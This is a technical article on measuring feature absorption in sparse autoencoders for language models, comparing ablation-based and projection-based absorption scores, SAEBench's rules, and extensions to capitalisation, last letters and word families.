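The example of "short" comes from the layer 3 SAE with 16k latents and an L0 of 59. Latent 6510 looks like a detector for "starts with S" and has an F1 of 0.81. It fires on "snake", "soggy", "steam", "soccer" and "sax". It does not fire on "short", even though the probe classifies "short" correctly and the model can spell it. Latent 1085, which responds to variants of "short", fires instead.

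The decoder direction of latent 6510 has a cosine of 0.52 with the S probe, while that of latent 1085 has a cosine of 0.12. But latent 1085 fires on "short" about five times as strongly as latent 6510 presumably fires on other S-words, since latent 6510 does not fire on "short". Multiplying relative strength by cosine gives 5 × 0.12 = 0.60 for latent 1085 and 0.52 for latent 6510, so latent 1085 supplies about as much of the probe direction as latent 6510, the main latent, normally would.

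This doesn't yet show that the model relies on latent 1085 to spell "short". To test that, Chanin and colleagues used ablation, which means switching off one component and measuring what changes. They passed the activation through the SAE and added back the reconstruction error, so that the model's output stayed the same at first. Then they set one latent to zero at the word's position, let the remaining layers run, and compared the model's preference for the correct letter before and after. They measured this preference as

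m = g(y) − (1/25) Σ g(l),

where g is the logit, the raw score that the model gives to each possible next token, y is the correct letter, and the sum runs over the 25 wrong letters. A fall of 1 in m makes the correct letter about 2.7 times less likely relative to a typical wrong one.

Switching off latent 1085 lowered m by more than 6, which corresponds to a factor of at least 400. All the other latents had effects well below 0.5.

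Latent 1085 probably also carries other information about the word, such as its meaning. Losing that information could have lowered m, since the model can't spell a word it can't identify. So Chanin and colleagues removed the probe direction from latent 1085 and repeated the ablation with what was left. Latent 1085 was then no longer among the ten latents with the largest effects. The component of its decoder direction along the probe makes up only 1.4% of the squared length (0.12²), but it accounts for nearly all of the effect on spelling. This is strong evidence of absorption, but only for one word in one SAE.

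The two-feature model must be adjusted to fit these numbers. It gave the parent and child equal strength, so full absorption lowered the cosine between the parent's encoder and f₁ to 0.71. On "short", the letter is a small part of latent 1085's output. If the letter contributes 1 unit and the rest of the word contributes 4.9, the activation is f₁ + 4.9f₂ and the child's latent fires at 5. An encoder direction of f₁ − f₂/4.9 then keeps the parent's latent from firing on "short", and its cosine with f₁ is 0.98. Absorbing one such word would therefore barely change a direction score. Absorbing 40 such words, each with its own orthogonal direction, would lower the cosine to 0.61, but the score still wouldn't show which words were absorbed.

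### The ablation score step by step

Chanin and colleagues turned this case study into a score that they could calculate for every letter and SAE:

1. Find the main latents with k-sparse probes, increasing k from 1. An additional latent counts as a main latent if it raises F1 by more than 0.03.
2. List the test tokens that start with the letter, that the linear probe classifies correctly, and on which every main latent is silent. If there are more than 200, take a random sample of 200 and estimate the total from it.
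3. For each of these tokens, estimate the ablation effect of every latent.
4. Count the token as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect has a cosine above 0.025 with the probe and its effect is at least 1.0 larger than the next largest.
5. Divide the number of absorbed tokens by the number of tokens with this first letter that the probe classifies correctly.

For example, suppose the probe correctly identifies 1,000 S-tokens and at least one main latent fires on 800 of them. If 120 of the remaining 200 pass the tests in step 4, the score is 0.12.

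Running the model again for every latent would be slow, so step 3 approximates the ablation effects with integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from zero activation to the actual activation.

Step 1 keeps ordinary feature splitting from being counted as absorption. In a layer 0 SAE with 16k latents and an L0 of 105, latent 7112 fires on tokens that start with lowercase l and latent 7657 on those that start with capital L. Going from one latent to two raised the F1 for "starts with L" by about 0.08, and each further latent added less than 0.01. Both latents therefore count as main latents, and a capital-L token that activates only latent 7657 is not a miss. For N, no additional latent raised F1 by as much as 0.01, so N has only one main latent.

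Chanin and colleagues set the three thresholds by inspecting the data. They describe each as lying within a range of values that would give similar results:

| Test | Threshold | Range they consider suitable |
|---|---|---|
| F1 gained from an additional main latent | 0.03 | 0.01 to 0.05 |
| Cosine between the absorbing latent and the probe | 0.025 | 0 to 0.05 |
| Lead over the next largest ablation effect | 1.0 | 0.5 to 3.0 |

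The cosine test is very weak. Gemma-2-2B's activations have 2,304 dimensions, so the cosine between the probe and a random direction has a standard deviation of about 1/√2304 ≈ 0.02, and roughly one random direction in nine would exceed the 0.025 threshold. Decoder directions are not random, but the comparison indicates how low the threshold is. Chanin and colleagues intended the test mainly as a quick filter to avoid unnecessary ablations. They report that most of the absorbing latents they detected had cosines of 0.05 to 0.15.

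Most of the evidence therefore comes from the ablation lead. The score doesn't repeat the second test on "short", where removing the probe direction made the effect disappear. Without that test, a token could count as absorbed because the dominant latent gives later layers the identity of the word, from which they compute its first letter. The higher cosines in typical cases make this less likely, but the score can't rule it out for an individual token. It would be useful to run the test on a large sample of the tokens that the score counts and measure how often the effect disappears.

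### How the rate varies

The absorption rate was higher in SAEs with a lower L0, as the toy models suggest, and in wider SAEs, which have room for more latents that respond to single words. The rate averaged over letters reached roughly 0.35 in the worst SAEs. Absorption showed no obvious trend across layers 0 to 17.

Absorption rates varied widely by letter. The highest rate in any SAE was roughly 0.8 for M but only about 0.2 for Z, and the SAEs with the highest rates for one letter did not necessarily have the highest rates for another. An average over all 26 letters can therefore be moderate even when the latent for one letter is almost useless.

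Measuring the preference for the correct letter differently had little effect. In layers 0 to 3, Chanin and colleagues replaced the average of the wrong letters' logits with the highest one. The curves had nearly the same shape, and using the average gave slightly lower rates.

kubadvorak, in *Does the standard SAE feature-absorption metric over-report?*, describes an independent and unreviewed rerun on the 16k Gemma Scope SAEs at layer 12. The rate fell from 0.127 at an L0 of 22 to 0.010 at an L0 of 445, with a mean of 0.032. The post compares this curve with results from a later absorption score that uses projection, so the numbers may not be directly comparable with those of Chanin and colleagues. The direction of the trend is the same.

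The early evidence all came from one model and one SAE design. Chanin and colleagues then trained their own SAEs on the first eight layers of two other small language models, Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, and found absorption there too. These SAEs used the standard penalty on the sum of activations instead of the JumpReLU design, and all were trained with the same penalty coefficient, on 500 million tokens each. Their L0 ranged from 25 to 50 for Qwen2 and from 27 to 110 for Llama. Absorption is therefore not peculiar to Gemma Scope, but the replication provides little evidence about absorption at the high L0 values in the Gemma results.

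The ablation score also depends on how well the model does the task. kubadvorak varied the model's first-letter accuracy by changing the number of solved examples in the prompt and corrupting some of them. With the same SAE throughout, the ablation score rose from 0.011 to 0.030 as accuracy rose from 0.53 to 0.97. This is likely because ablating a latent can't lower the correct letter's logit by much if the model barely favours that letter. A low score might therefore reflect a poor prompt or a weak model, so comparisons between SAEs are safest when the prompt and model stay fixed.

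### How much of the low recall is absorption

A latent can have low recall without absorption, for instance because its threshold is too high or because it represents something narrower than the letter. The SAE may have failed to learn a first-letter latent at all. Some information about the letter may also be in the reconstruction error, which no latent represents. Chanin and colleagues add that error back before each ablation, so the model can still use it to identify the letter, and switching off any one latent may have little effect. The method correctly counts such a token as a miss but not as absorbed.

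The published rates don't give the share of misses that absorption explains, because they divide by all the tokens that the probe classifies correctly. To get that share, we have to divide the rate by the proportion of those tokens on which all main latents are silent. The same rate can then mean very different things:

| Tokens on which a main latent fires | Absorption rate | Share of misses that count as absorbed |
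|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.10 | 20% |
| 80% | 0.10 | 50% |
| 90% | 0.10 | 100% |

In the first row, absorption is a minor cause of low recall and most of the misses need another explanation, while in the last row it explains all of them. For latent 6510, an F1 of 0.81 implies a recall of at least 0.68, even if its precision is perfect. Absorption could therefore affect at most about a third of the S-tokens in that SAE, and we can't work out the actual share from the F1 alone. In an early version of their paper, Chanin and colleagues offer absorption as only a "partial explanation" of low recall, and these results don't support a stronger claim.

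This also complicates the trend with L0. SAEs with a low L0 have lower recall, so more tokens reach the ablation test. They also have fewer latents active on each token, which makes it easier for a single latent to lead by 1.0. At a high L0, two or three latents may each carry part of the letter information, and then none would have the required lead, even if the main latent didn't fire because of them. These effects could explain some of the rise in the rate at low L0. Given the toy-model results, I still expect absorption itself to increase, but by an uncertain amount. Publishing the share of misses alongside the rate would help with the effect of lower recall, but not with the effect of having fewer active latents.

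Chanin and colleagues find absorption in latents with high recall, so it isn't simply a side effect of choosing too low an L0. Raising L0 lowers the measured absorption rate, but the first-letter latents then lose precision, and no combination of width and L0 in Gemma Scope removed the gap between the latents and the probe.

The score counts vocabulary entries, so if common words are more likely to have their own latents, the share of running text that absorption affects could be much larger than the rate. But one absorbing latent can account for several entries, as latent 1085 might for different ways of writing "short".

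### What the score misses

Chanin and colleagues consider their score an underestimate because they designed it to show that absorption exists, and so counted only the clearest cases. Every main latent must be completely inactive, which excludes partial absorption. One latent must also have a clearly larger ablation effect than the others. If two latents jointly replace the main latent and have ablation effects of 3.0 and 2.5, the difference is only 0.5 and the token doesn't count, even though the main latent has failed in the same way as on "short".

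As in the two-feature model, step 1 can misclassify an absorbing latent as a main one, but latents for single words rarely cover enough of a letter's tokens for this to happen.

This supports the claim that the score misses real cases. It doesn't show that all the cases it counts are genuine, and nobody has a list of absorbed tokens in Gemma-2-2B to check them against. The score is a lower bound only if there are fewer false positives than missed cases. I think this is likely for first letters, given the lead the score requires and the typical cosines, but it is still an assumption.

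The score also stops working in later layers. The ablation takes place at the word's position, but the model produces its answer at the end of the prompt. By the later layers, attention heads, which move information between positions, have already copied the letter to the end. Chanin and colleagues located this step with activation patching, which replaces activations at chosen layers and positions and measures the effect on the answer. On a sample prompt, the copying happened at around layer 18.

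After that, switching off a latent at the word's position has almost no effect on the answer, whatever the latent represents. The score would be close to zero even if absorption were widespread, so Chanin and colleagues report it only for layers 0 to 17 of the model's 26. They believe absorption continues in the later layers. To measure it there, they suggest replacing the ablation with a calculation of how much of the probe direction each latent supplies, but this calculation would not directly show that the model uses the latent.

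## The SAEBench absorption score and its use of projection

The calculation that Chanin and colleagues suggested for later layers is now the usual way to measure absorption, largely because of SAEBench, a benchmark that Karvonen and colleagues presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2025. Its eight evaluations cover reconstruction, the match between latents and labelled concepts, how easily a language model can describe what a latent responds to, and whether a researcher can change one concept without disturbing others. Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 SAEs to run it on, covering seven designs, widths of 4k, 16k and 65k latents, and L0 values from about 20 to 1,000. Half of these SAEs were trained on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and the rest on layer 8 of Pythia-160M.

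SAEBench's absorption evaluation keeps the first-letter task but replaces ablation with projection. David Chanin, who worked on the original score, helped implement this one, so it is a revision of the original rather than a competing score.

### Why projection replaced ablation

Chanin and colleagues list three drawbacks of ablation in an appendix. The model has to perform the task reliably when prompted and answer in a single token, which rules out many concepts. The score fails in late layers, after the model has copied the letter to the end of the prompt. Ablation is also slow, which is a problem for a benchmark of hundreds of SAEs. Karvonen and colleagues wanted each SAE to take no more than one or two hours. Even with projection, the absorption score takes 26 minutes to compute per SAE on a consumer graphics card, compared with 3 minutes for sparse probing.

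Karvonen and colleagues say they made the change mainly because of the layer limit. They also evaluated Gemma Scope SAEs at layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B, which is too late for ablation.

Projection measures how much of the probe direction a latent writes. Let x be the model's activation vector, p the probe direction with length 1, zᵢ the activation of latent i, and dᵢ its decoder direction. The latent's share is

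shareᵢ = zᵢ(dᵢ · p) / (x · p).

A latent's share is its contribution along the probe direction divided by the total amount of that direction in the activation. In the simplest version of the rule, a latent counts as a substitute if its share exceeds a threshold. Chanin and colleagues describe two ways to relax this rule. One adds up the shares of several latents, and the other lets the main latents fire weakly, as long as their combined share stays below a second threshold. They don't recommend values for these thresholds.

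In the two-feature model, this calculation recovers the degree of absorption, δ, exactly. When both features are present, the parent's latent contributes 1 − δ along f₁ and the child's latent contributes δ, for a total of 1. The child's share is therefore δ, so unlike activation overlap, it rises steadily from the start as absorption increases.

### Full and fractional absorption

SAEBench has had two published rules for scoring absorption. The first, which Karvonen and colleagues described in a blog post for the beta release in December 2024, gives each token a 0 or a 1, so its average is a rate of full absorption. The rule in the 2025 paper gives each token a fraction, which averages to the mean fractional absorption.

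| | Ablation score | Full projection score (December 2024) | Fractional projection score (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 gain for an additional main latent | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Condition on the main latents | All silent | Fail to classify the token | Contribute less than the whole projection |
| Number of substitutes | One | One | Any number |
| Minimum cosine with the probe | 0.025 | 0.025 | None |
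| Minimum effect or share | Lead of 1.0 in ablation effect | Share of 0.4 | None |
| Value for each token | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 | 0 to 1 |

Of the three values researchers often quote as SAEBench's defaults (0.03, 0.025 and 0.4), only 0.03 matches the 2025 paper. The cosine threshold of 0.025 comes from the ablation score. The blog post also attributes the threshold of 0.4 to Chanin and colleagues, but their appendix gives no value for it.

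For the fractional score, let M be the total contribution of the main latents along the probe direction, and let A be the total contribution of all other latents whose contributions are positive. If the probe classifies the token correctly and M is less than x · p, the token's score is

A / (A + M).

Otherwise the score is 0. The 2025 paper's definition includes a minimum cosine, a minimum share and a cap on the number of substitutes, but the paper sets these to −1, 0 and the number of latents in the SAE, respectively, so they exclude nothing. According to the documentation for the suite's code, SAE Bench's *A framework for evaluating sparse autoencoders*, the default configuration files contain the paper's settings.

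Neither published description excludes any letters. The paper averages the score over all test tokens that the probe classifies correctly, so letters with more vocabulary entries count for more. Suppose there are 1,000 S-tokens with a mean score of 0.30 and 20 Z-tokens with a mean score of 0. Averaging over tokens gives 0.29, but averaging the two letters' means gives 0.15. The paper plots 1 minus the absorption score so that higher is better, while the December 2024 plots show absorption itself.

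### One token under both rules

The following numbers are invented. Suppose that the activation for the token "solar" has a projection of 10 on the "starts with S" probe, and that five latents are active:

| Latent | Activation | Cosine with probe | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Starts with S" (main latent) | 4 | 0.50 | 2.0 |
| "Solar" | 30 | 0.15 | 4.5 |
| Energy | 20 | 0.05 | 1.0 |
| Adjectives | 25 | 0.02 | 0.5 |
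| Newspaper text | 20 | −0.03 | −0.6 |

The contributions add up to 7.4, and the other 2.6 comes from the SAE's offset and its reconstruction error.

Under the full rule, we first decide whether the main latent missed the token. If its activation must exceed 6 to count as a detection, it missed the token. In that case, the token scores 1 because the "solar" latent has a high enough cosine and a share of 0.45. For the fractional score, A = 4.5 + 1.0 + 0.5 = 6.0 and M = 2.0, which gives 6.0/8.0 = 0.75.

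Small changes to the example affect the two scores differently:

| Change | Full | Fractional |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.75 |
| The main latent only has to fire above 3 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Two latents contribute 2.5 and 2.0 in place of the "solar" latent | 0 | 0.75 |
| The main latent is silent | 1 | 1.00 |
| The main latent is silent and only the adjective latent contributes positively | 0 | 1.00 |
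| The "solar" latent counts as a main latent | 0 | 0.19 |

The fractional score handles partial absorption and shared substitutes better than the ablation score does. It doesn't depend on the firing threshold, and it stays the same whether one latent or two act as the substitute. Karvonen and colleagues introduced it because they had seen both patterns when inspecting SAEs by hand. In some SAEs, most cases of absorption involved one or both patterns, which supports the view that the ablation score misses many real cases.

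### Misses without a substitute

The fractional score has a problem when the main latent is inactive and only the adjective latent contributes. No other latent has taken over representing the letter. The adjective latent supplies a twentieth of the probe direction, probably by chance, yet the token counts as completely absorbed.

This follows from the formula. When every main latent is silent, M is 0 and the score is A/A = 1, however small A is. With 20 or more active latents, at least one will almost always have a positive contribution. Let r be the share of correctly classified tokens on which some main latent fires. The mean fractional score is then at least about 1 − r, whatever the reason for the misses. (This assumes that x · p is positive on these tokens, which it normally should be if the probe recognises the letter.)

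Suppose a first-letter latent misses a fifth of its tokens only because its threshold is too high. Its fractional score would be at least 0.20 even with no absorption, while the ablation score could correctly be 0. The older rule's minimum share of 0.4 would exclude most of these misses. A nonzero minimum share in the newer rule would do the same and could still apply to the combined share of several substitutes.

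The mean also doesn't show how absorption is distributed across tokens. A score of 0.30 could come from an SAE whose main latents don't fire on 30% of tokens and supply all the positive contributions on the rest, or from one whose main latents fire on every token but supply only 70% of the positive contributions. The first SAE has a recall of 0.70, while the second could have a recall of 1.00. To judge whether a latent works as a classifier, Chanin and colleagues prefer to count only cases in which the main latents are fully off, but they consider a score that includes partial absorption more useful for estimating an SAE's overall absorption.

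### Incidental contributions

Even when the main latent works normally, other active latents will have small cosines with the probe. The fractional score adds up the positive ones and leaves out the negative ones, so the negative ones can't cancel the positive ones.

A rough calculation shows how much unrelated latents could raise the score. Random cosines in Gemma-2-2B have a standard deviation of 0.021, so each random latent contributes an average of 0.0083 times its activation if negative values count as zero. Suppose the main latent has a cosine of 0.52 and fires at 10, and 58 unrelated latents also fire at 10. The main latent contributes 5.2 and the others contribute about 4.8 in total, so the score is 0.48 even though there is no absorption.

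The condition that M must be less than x · p removes some of these cases. If the random contributions add up to a negative number, the main latent contributes more than the whole projection and the token scores 0. This would happen about half the time, so the average would be nearer 0.25 than 0.48. But the condition also makes the score jump where x · p crosses M. If M is 8.0 and A is 2.0, the token scores 0.20 when the whole projection is 8.1 and 0 when it is 7.9.

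Decoder directions aren't random, and activations vary a lot between latents, so the real background level could be quite different. Recalculating the score with random directions in place of the probe would give a useful baseline. kubadvorak used such a baseline for a different version of the projection score, and it would be at least as useful here because the published settings have no minimum contribution.

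### The choice of probe and main latents

The projection score uses the probe direction as the model's own direction for the letter. But logistic regression finds a direction that separates the training examples, which can include other concepts correlated with the label. Suppose the probe has a cosine of 0.95 with the true letter direction and 0.31 with an unrelated concept. If the main latent writes the letter at a strength of 5 and another latent writes the unrelated concept at a strength of 10, they contribute about 4.75 and 3.1 to the projection onto the probe. The fractional score can then be 0.40 even though the main latent represents the letter completely.

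The full score's denominator also includes the part of the projection that is common to all activations, which the SAE's offset can supply without any latent firing. If that common part is 4 and the whole projection on a token is 10, a substitute has to supply 4 of the remaining 6 units to reach a share of 0.4. The same threshold is therefore stricter for some letters than for others, depending on the average activation. Subtracting the average activation before projecting would make the letters easier to compare.

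The choice of main latents can affect the score even more. In the example, counting the "solar" latent as a main latent lowered the fractional score from 0.75 to 0.19, although the SAE was the same. SAEBench keeps the F1 rule for adding main latents and stops the search at k = 10, so a single large child can still count as a main latent and hide the absorption.

The opposite error, counting ordinary feature splitting as absorption, is also possible. Suppose an SAE has one latent for lowercase s and one for capital S, but the test vocabulary contains few words with a capital S. The capital-S latent may then raise F1 by only 0.02. It would count as a substitute, and every capital-S token on which the lowercase latent does not activate would score 1. Reporting the number of main latents for each letter would make both errors easier to spot.

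### Representation and use

Projection works at every layer, and it doesn't require the model to answer a question correctly. When kubadvorak varied the model's first-letter accuracy, a projection score stayed near 0.60 while the ablation score rose. Projection is therefore more suitable than ablation for comparing models that differ in ability, as long as a linear probe can detect the concept in both.

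The projection score provides no evidence that the model uses the substitute latent. Chanin and colleagues tested this directly for latent 1085, whereas using the projection score means assuming it for every latent and every token. The assumption can be wrong, because a linear probe can find information that the model never uses, and a latent can have a component along the probe direction that makes no difference to the output. On capitalisation, kubadvorak reports some absorption when it is measured by projection and none when it is measured by ablation.

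Someone who uses a latent to detect a concept mainly needs to know when it fails to activate, and whether the model uses the substitute matters little for that. Explaining how the model produces an answer does require causal evidence. At layer 19, the model may have already read the letter from an earlier layer even if the projection score is high, so a high score is weak evidence of how the model spells the word.

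### Trends with L0 and width

Across the SAEBench suite, absorption falls as L0 rises. Karvonen and colleagues recommend an L0 of 50 to 150 as a compromise, because a higher L0 also improves reconstruction but tends to make individual latents harder to interpret.

The trend runs in the same direction as in the toy models and the ablation score, but the fractional score isn't fully independent confirmation, because lower recall at low L0 could again explain some of the trend. Incidental contributions should raise the score as L0 increases, since more latents can contribute by chance. They might hide part of a real fall in absorption, but they are unlikely to have caused the fall in the score.

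Wider SAEs have more absorption. Karvonen and colleagues averaged the scores of SAEs with an L0 between 40 and 200, and found that absorption increased from 4k to 65k latents in every design, though only slightly in Matryoshka SAEs, which learn several levels of detail at once. Absorption also increased from 16k to 1 million latents in the Gemma Scope SAEs for both Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, consistent with the ablation results.

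All the SAEs in the suite were trained on the same 500 million tokens, regardless of width. Wider SAEs may need more training, and the December 2024 post reports that absorption increases with training time. The effect of width could therefore be larger if every SAE were trained for as long as it needed. Gemma Scope's SAEs were trained on far more data, which would also complicate comparisons with the suite.

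An SAE can reconstruct activations better than another and still have more absorption. Gated SAEs, which compute whether a latent fires separately from how strongly it fires, reconstruct activations better than P-anneal SAEs, which gradually change the form of the sparsity penalty during training. But P-anneal SAEs consistently have less absorption.

The results on Pythia-160M differ substantially from those on Gemma-2-2B. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the smaller model represents spelling and other labelled concepts less robustly, and base their main comparisons on Gemma. The projection score only counts tokens that the probe classifies correctly, but this doesn't make the models equivalent, because the tokens that remain for a weak model may be unusually easy and its probe direction may be less reliable.

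### Comparing published scores

Karvonen and colleagues reversed one of their findings about absorption. In the December 2024 beta, ReLU SAEs, the standard design with a penalty on the sum of activations, had less absorption than the newer TopK and JumpReLU designs. After the team improved the training of the ReLU SAEs, that design had the most absorption of any. They believe the earlier ReLU SAEs scored well because many of their latents were dead, meaning they never fired. This is plausible, since an SAE with 65k mostly dead latents is effectively much narrower, and narrower SAEs have less absorption. But the published scoring rule also changed between the two releases, from full to fractional absorption. Scoring both sets of SAEs under both rules would separate the two explanations.

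A later post by kubadvorak changes the settings again. It requires a single dominant latent, with a dominance ratio of 3, while the 2025 paper accepts any number of substitutes. With the single-latent rule, the rate for first letters is 0.53, far above the mean of 0.032 in the same post's rerun on Gemma Scope. The first figure is probably higher because it counts only candidate tokens, which the main latent has already missed. If a tenth of all tokens were candidates, a rate of 0.53 among them would be 0.053 overall.

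kubadvorak also notes that the rerun's rates are about a third of those that SAEBench reports for its own JumpReLU SAEs, and attributes the difference to Google's better training of Gemma Scope. This is doubtful, given that longer training increased absorption in the SAEBench beta. A stricter rule could produce the same difference even if the SAEs had identical amounts of absorption.

A paper that reports "the SAEBench absorption score" should say whether the score is full or fractional, which thresholds it used, and which tokens are in the denominator. SAEBench offers a fixed version of the code that reproduces the published results. Its documentation recommends training several SAEs at different L0 values, along with comparable baselines, because many of the scores are strongly correlated with sparsity. Two SAEs scored with identical settings can get different scores simply because one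 has an L0 of 40 and the other 150.

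## Absorption scores on capitalisation, last letters and word families

Nearly all measurements of absorption so far, and the thresholds of the ablation score, come from first-letter spelling. First letters are unusual labels because each letter has many vocabulary entries, no single word accounts for much of the letter's total, and a word keeps its first letter regardless of context or capitalisation. Capitalisation, days of the week and kinds of fruit each lack at least one of these properties, so a score that works on first letters could fail on them.

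### Last letters and capital letters

Jakub Dvořák, who publishes as kubadvorak, applied both scores to other labels in 2026. His report has public code but has not been peer reviewed. In the same SAEs, absorption fell as L0 rose for both first and last letters, but it was higher for last letters at middle and high L0. The two-feature model gives a reason to expect absorption for last letters, because the word "short" implies "ends with T" as surely as it implies "starts with S", so a latent for the word can absorb either.

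The harder test used labels that don't concern a particular letter, such as whether a token is capitalised, is all capitals, or has a common suffix. Candidate tokens were those that have the label but don't activate the main latent. Only capitalisation had many candidates. The other labels had 9 to 33 each, and kubadvorak treats those results as anecdotes.

| Measurement | Result |
|---|---|
| Projection, capitalisation | 0.12 of 130 tokens (95% interval 0.077 to 0.191) |
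| Projection, random directions | 0.03 (95% interval 0.014 to 0.081) |
| Projection, first letters | 0.53 |
| Ablation, capitalisation, Gemma-2-2B | 0 of 727 tokens |
| Ablation, capitalisation, Gemma-2-9B | 0 of 273 tokens |
| Ablation, first letters, Gemma-2-9B | 0.045 |

This version of the projection score requires a single dominant latent. A rate of 0.12 means 16 of 130 tokens, compared with about four for random directions. If the random baseline also came from 130 tokens, a gap this large would arise by chance about 1% of the time. The effect is probably real, but the gap is only about a dozen tokens.

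Three controls make the zero from ablation more informative. Gemma-2-9B answers the capitalisation question correctly 91% of the time, so the model can do the task. The ablation score detects absorption for first letters at the same layer and L0. When kubadvorak lowered the model's first-letter accuracy to about 0.9, the first-letter absorption rate was still about 0.017 to 0.035. At 0.017, we would expect about five absorbed tokens among 273, and the chance of finding none would be about 1%. Capitalisation therefore seems to differ from spelling under this score.

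### What the disagreement could mean

kubadvorak concludes that the projection score reports too much. Capitalisation is common and correlates with many other concepts, so an SAE with 16k latents plausibly spreads it over several of them, which the post attributes to hedging. One of these latents can then have the largest share of the probe direction without substituting for anything. The probe may add to the problem. A probe for capitals could easily pick up a component for personal names, and a latent for names would then dominate the projection even if the model never used it to answer the question.

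But the ablation score could also miss some absorption, because it doesn't count cases where several latents act together as the substitute. A score of zero therefore rules out only a common single substitute. The required lead of 1.0 comes from a task with 25 wrong answers and may not suit a question with only two possible answers.

Spreading explains why both scores are lower for capitalisation than for first letters, since this version of the projection score also requires one dominant latent. It doesn't explain the tokens on which projection found a dominant latent, because switching off that latent should have had a visible effect if the model relied on it. However, the two scores didn't cover exactly the same tokens, because their candidate pools differ in size.

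A small experiment could help decide between the two readings. On the tokens that projection flags, one could ablate the dominant latent alone, then the largest contributors together. If only the joint ablation has a large effect, the ablation score misses cases where several latents act as substitutes together. If neither has an effect, that would support the view that the projection score overstates absorption.

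Another possibility is that single-word latents rarely absorb capitalisation. Latent 1085 responds to several ways of writing "short". All of them start with S, so the latent can carry the letter's direction without error. If it also carried the direction for capitals, it would reconstruct the lowercase form badly. If absorption of capitalisation is rare, both scores would be roughly right.

kubadvorak acknowledges that the effects are close to zero throughout, that only one property had enough data, and that all the results come from one model family and one SAE design. The post also has no example in which trusting the projection score led someone to a wrong conclusion. It gives a good reason to run both scores on a new label, but it is weak evidence that projection fails in general.

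### Absorbing latents that are not children

In the usual account of absorption, the absorbing latent represents a child of the concept in a hierarchy. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* tests this on first letters in 36 SAEs, half of them TopK and half ReLU. A latent counts as absorbing if it carries the letter's direction in place of the main latents on at least three test tokens. There were 7,067 such latents, and none had a set of tokens that lay entirely inside the main latent's.

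Part of this result follows from absorption itself. An absorbing latent fires where the main latent doesn't, so the tokens that activate it can hardly be a subset of those that activate the main latent. The more informative finding is that about half of the tokens that activate absorbing latents don't start with the letter.

In one TopK SAE with 4k latents, the main latent for tokens that start with S has a recall of 0.77. It misses 682 test tokens, and other latents absorb 486 of them. Latent 2108 alone absorbs 306. It fires on tokens containing "st", including "isStatic" and "RestController", and only 56% of the tokens it fires on start with S. Starting with S and containing "st" do not imply each other, yet the main latent does not fire at all on "stasis" or "STOR". The ablation and projection scores can both detect such a case because neither requires the absorbing latent to represent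 a child concept. A researcher who looked for absorption only among known child concepts would miss it.

The paper also reports the share of misses that absorption explains, which the published ablation rates don't include. Absorbing latents account for 50% to 71% of a letter's misses in TopK SAEs with 16k or 65k latents and an L0 of up to 80, but only 19% across all the SAEs. In the 65k SAE with an L0 of 40, a letter has about 79 absorbing latents, and it takes 26 of them to cover half of the absorbed tokens. Some of the misses that absorption doesn't explain are words whose first letter the model represents weakly. For example, the main latent for B missed 84 Indonesian verbs beginning with "ber-" that the probe classified correctly, and only one of these counted as absorbed.

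These results can be used to check a score that takes less work to compute, since it needs labels but no probe. The score counts the tokens on which the main latent fails to fire but another latent specific to the letter does. A latent is specific to a letter if the letter's share of the latent's tokens is at least five times its share of all tokens. Across SAEs, this score has a correlation of 0.95 with the absorption rate, compared with 0.15 for the plain miss rate. In practice, then, the paper's set-based definition of absorption also needs to require that a substitute latent fires when the main one doesn't.

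The score that needs less compute wouldn't work for every label, though. If more than a fifth of all tokens have a label, that label can't be five times as common among any latent's tokens. Capitalisation may well be that common, in which case the factor would have to be lower.

First-letter labels also don't exactly match what the latents represent. For 55% of the combinations of SAE and letter, the smallest latent that covered most of the tokens starting with the letter had a median recall of 0.97, but fired on 2.7 times as many tokens as start with that letter. That implies a precision of about 0.36. Many of the extra tokens had the letter in second place, so the latent's concept is closer to "has this letter near the start". Some of the apparent failure to represent first letters may therefore be a mismatch between the label and the model's concept.

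### Ten word families

*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (Dalili and Mahdavi, 2026) extends the first-letter test to word families. The paper proposes an SAE design called SASA, in which latents come in small groups that switch on together. Each group can represent a concept that needs several dimensions, such as the months, which form a ring in the activations of some language models.

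Their ten families are weekdays, months, countries, US cities, numbers, colours, directions, seasons, languages and animals, with 4 to 16 members each. For each family they trained a linear probe on GPT-2's activations, using occurrences of the words in ordinary text. They then chose main latents and calculated absorption by projection, with the same thresholds as in their first-letter test. The table gives their results for SAEs with 24,576 latents and an L0 of 120, averaged over three training runs:

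| SAE design | First letters, mean | First letters, full | Families, mean | Families, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 21.7% | 22.8% | 52.7% | 25.0% |
| BatchTopK | 25.3% | 21.4% | 55.2% | 29.6% |
| Matryoshka | 37.5% | 35.0% | 46.4% | 25.2% |
| SASA | 11.3% | 8.7% | 23.9% | 10.9% |

Mean absorption is a version of the fractional score, and full absorption requires every main latent to be inactive. Mean absorption is higher for word families than for last letters in all four designs.

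The designs also rank differently on word families than on first letters. Matryoshka SAEs have the most absorption on first letters, but on families they have the lowest mean absorption of the three designs that use single latents. This reversal is uncertain because the TopK result for families has a standard deviation of 18 percentage points over the three runs. In SAEs with half as many latents, the three designs are within three points of each other on families. A good rank on first letters is therefore at best weak evidence of a good rank on families.

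SASA's advantage on families partly reflects how it was scored. On letters, Dalili and Mahdavi scored each of SASA's latents separately, as they did for the other designs. On families, they scored each group of six latents as one unit and compared it with single latents, so the score did not count any absorption between latents in the same group. When they reduced the groups to two latents, family absorption rose from 23.9% to 43.4%, close to the Matryoshka result, while first-letter absorption rose only from 11.3% to 13.9%.

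The groups do distinguish the members of a family. A linear classifier identified the member, such as which weekday it was, with 86.2% accuracy from one SASA group and 68.9% from up to six latents of the best other design. This comparison is fairer because both designs have the same number of latents. With up to 24 latents, the gap narrowed, with accuracies of 94.8% and 86.7% respectively.

In small families, the rule that selects main latents can hide absorption, as it does with one large child in the two-feature model. Suppose that a family has m equally common members, and that the main latent fires on all of them except one, which has its own latent. Adding that latent to the probe raises F1 by

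1 / (2m − 1).

The gain is 0.077 for the seven weekdays and 0.032 for a family of 16. Both exceed the 0.03 threshold carried over from first letters, so the absorbing latent counts as a main latent. An SAE in which "Monday" never activated the weekday latent could therefore have a family absorption of zero.

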